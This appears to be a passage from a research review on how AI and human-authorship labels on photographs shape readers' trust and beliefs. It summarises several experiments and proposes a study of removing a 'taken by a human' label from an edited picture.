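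The study had no group without a caption, so the 0.15 points could come from a penalty for AI, a benefit from the credit, or both. Long and colleagues also asked participants whether a skilled photographer had taken the picture and whether it looked edited. Those questions are more relevant to a human-authorship label than quality ratings, but the researchers left both out of their main measure.

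### "Made by a human" on real and generated faces

Mitrevska and colleagues tested a label almost identical to "taken by a human". They showed 30 people 240 faces, half of them photographs and half AI-generated, with the label "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label. Some labels were false. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and recorded their brain activity with EEG.

When a face had a label, each pause of the viewer's eyes was about 5% shorter. Viewers also paused about 4% more often on labelled AI faces, but hardly more often on labelled photographs. Total viewing time stayed about the same, so viewers seem to have divided it between more places.

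The EEG evidence is weaker. The researchers report a larger P3, a brain response linked to re-evaluating something, when a label contradicted the face's true origin. The estimated increase over unlabelled faces was 0.17 microvolts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.36, so there may have been no increase.

They also conclude that viewers had no reliable way to reject a wrong label. This is hard to reconcile with their choice of AI faces, which an earlier group of 169 people had consistently recognised as artificial. After each face, participants rated how strongly they agreed that someone had used generative AI to create it. Those ratings could show whether people believed the label "Made by a human" on an AI face, but the paper doesn't report them.

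### Suspicion of real photographs

Readers can suspect AI without seeing a label. Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, published a test of this in August 2026. Pipeline Mag reports that 77 American adults each looked at six versions of a fictional consulting firm's homepage, three with AI-generated pictures and three with real stock photographs, for ten seconds per version. Ratings of trust and professionalism were statistically indistinguishable between the two sets. But participants who suspected a picture was AI-generated gave the whole site lower ratings, even when they were wrong. One of them dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated".

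That result comes without a significance test or a count of suspicious participants. Adena and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger sample. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and it made no clear difference whether they had seen the photograph or the AI picture.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign people's suspicions about a photograph, and someone who already distrusts a news site may be quicker to call its pictures fake. They therefore looked only at the change in belief that their randomly assigned labels had caused. By that measure, believing that the picture was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the site, but the estimate for the newsletter was too imprecise to be useful, so the study doesn't establish that suspicion of a photograph drives readers away.

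One participant thought the AI label applied to more than the picture: "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." If other readers reason this way, an AI label on the flood photograph could make them doubt the reporting as well as the picture of the street.

Suspicion may also depend on what else people expect to see. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Most photographs online now appear in a similar mixture of human and AI images, so labels may matter more than they would have a few years ago.

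### "Edited with AI" and "generated by AI"

A combined label, such as "photo by a person, altered by software", can work only if readers understand the difference between editing a picture and generating one. No published experiment appears to have compared what people believe about the same picture when it is labelled as edited and when it is labelled as generated.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly associated both "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Manipulated" by itself to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Readers might take "Altered" the same way, which would be unfair to a photographer who had only removed dust. Gamage and colleagues found that all ten label designs they compared led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. Because this result combines the two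 beliefs, it doesn't show whether people could tell generated content from edited content, which is the distinction a combined label is supposed to convey.

Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that AI had written the entire text. If people read labels on photographs the same way, they will take a short AI label on a retouched picture to mean that no camera was involved. This fits the complaints that led Meta to change the wording of its label.

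Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held five focus groups, with 18 people in total. Some participants suggested separate labels such as "edited with AI" or "enhanced with AI". A few thought minor edits needed no label, while others wanted one for every AI edit because even a subtle change can affect the meaning. One worried that separate labels would make the system too complicated. These opinions don't show what people would infer from the labels in practice.

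Advertising researchers have compared AI-edited pictures with AI-generated ones, but not their labels. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, ads created entirely by AI did much better than human designs that AI had modified. In a field test on Google's advertising network, people clicked on the fully generated ads 19% more often than on the human ones. The ads looked different, so the result probably reflects their designs more than people's beliefs about how they were made.

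LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed*, a prototype social media feed from the MIT Media Lab, comes closest to testing a detailed combined label. People who post pictures list the AI techniques they used, explain why they used them, attach the original and outline the generated areas. Viewers can open this record or blur the areas that AI changed.

Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. On a five-point credibility scale, they gave a fully generated picture an average of 1.53, a partly generated one 2.33 and an unaltered one 4.27. This suggests that people can treat an edited photograph as between real and invented. But the three pictures showed different things, so the labels may not explain the difference in ratings, and 15 people is a very small sample.

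In 26 of 135 evaluations, viewers were comfortable with how the post disclosed AI but doubted that the picture was authentic. A good label should produce this response when AI has invented the scene.

The 15 people who posted pictures had more trouble. LeeYouk gave them all the same photograph of a gravesite and described how a reporter had enhanced it with AI. Between them, they chose seven different techniques to describe the edit. Six people chose colour recalibration, three chose visual enhancement and two chose audio cleanup, which does not apply to a still photograph. Seven outlined no altered area, four outlined part of the picture and four outlined nearly all of it. Nine people attached a source image to another picture, although it came without an original.

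None of this was necessarily dishonest, but it suggests that a combined label will often be wrong when people fill it in from memory or from someone else's description. This is another reason for the editing software itself to record the technique and the area edited. Automatic detection is a poor substitute, since the detector in LeeYouk's prototype caught 73% of fully generated test pictures but only 35% of AI-edited ones.

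### Trust ratings and true beliefs

The table compares what each experiment measured with what someone deciding on a human-authorship label would need to know.

| Experiment | Main outcome | Belief about who or what made the picture | Belief about what had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether the claim was true | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Authenticity of the picture | Only through authenticity | Not measured |
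| Adena and colleagues | Demand for the newsletter | Yes or no to "AI-generated" | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues, in Pipeline Mag | Authenticity and intention to buy | Only through authenticity | Not measured |
| Long and colleagues | Quality of the picture, impression of the person | Asked, but not in the main measure | Whether it looked edited, but not where |
| Mitrevska and colleagues | Eye movements and brain responses | Asked, but not reported | Not measured |
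| LeeYouk | Credibility and willingness to share | Not tested separately | Viewers' own reports of understanding the edits |

A trust rating is a poor substitute for measuring these beliefs. A good label on the altered flood photograph should make readers doubt the shop front but not the flood, and a single rating can't record both judgments. Suppose two readers each rate their trust in the picture at three out of five. One knows that the flood was real and the shop front was invented, while the other can't tell whether AI made the whole scene. Their ratings are the same even though the label worked only for the first reader.

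For the same reason, a label's effect on trust doesn't by itself show whether the label is helpful or harmful. Leaving "taken by a human" on the altered photograph might well produce the highest trust of any option, by persuading readers that the shop front is real.

### An experiment on removing the label

Researchers don't appear to have published an experiment in which they removed a human-authorship label from a photograph after an edit and then asked readers what they believed, though such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run.

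Researchers could build a realistic news page with a dozen camera photographs and edit two of them. In one, a model would remove a dust spot. In the other, it would replace a blurred shop front with a sharp, invented one. The researchers would keep the originals, so they would know the correct answer to every question. They would randomly assign each participant to one of five treatments of the edited pictures:

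1. "Taken by a human" stays.
2. The label disappears and nothing replaces it.
3. "AI" replaces it.
4. "Photo by a person, altered by software" replaces it.
5. A specific label replaces it, such as "Photo by a person. AI redrew the shop front."

Half of the people in each group would see "taken by a human" on all the unedited photographs, and the other half would see those photographs without labels. This would test the prediction that a missing label matters only where readers expect one.

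Participants would read the page at their own pace, without any warning about AI. They would then answer these questions about each edited picture, with "don't know" as an option:

- Did a person take this photograph with a camera?
- Did software change what it shows after that?
- If so, which part? (They would click on the picture.)
- Did this street flood?
- What kind of shop is on the corner, and how sure are you?

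The main result would be the share of people who answered both of the first two questions correctly. The researchers should also report separately how many people believed that AI invented the flood and how many believed that the shop front is real, because an editor may consider one mistake much worse than the other. Answers about the picture with the dust spot would show whether a label makes people doubt a photograph they could safely trust.

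The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a comparison between two groups in which about half the people answer correctly, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *δ*²

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 people per group, or 3,900 for all ten combinations. Detecting one as small as the 4.3 points in Adena's experiment would require about 2,100 per group, or 21,000 in total. It makes sense to start with the smaller study, because a label that helps fewer than one reader in ten would be a weak reason to redesign browsers.

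If people who see no label trust the shop front as much as those who see "taken by a human", removing the label hasn't protected them. If they are also more likely to think that AI invented the flood, removing the label is worse than keeping it. The combined label could fail too, if "altered by software" makes as many people doubt the flood as "AI" does. The specific label should work best, but only among people who read it. If it works no better than no label, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a larger label on the picture itself, and track participants' eyes to see whether they looked at it.
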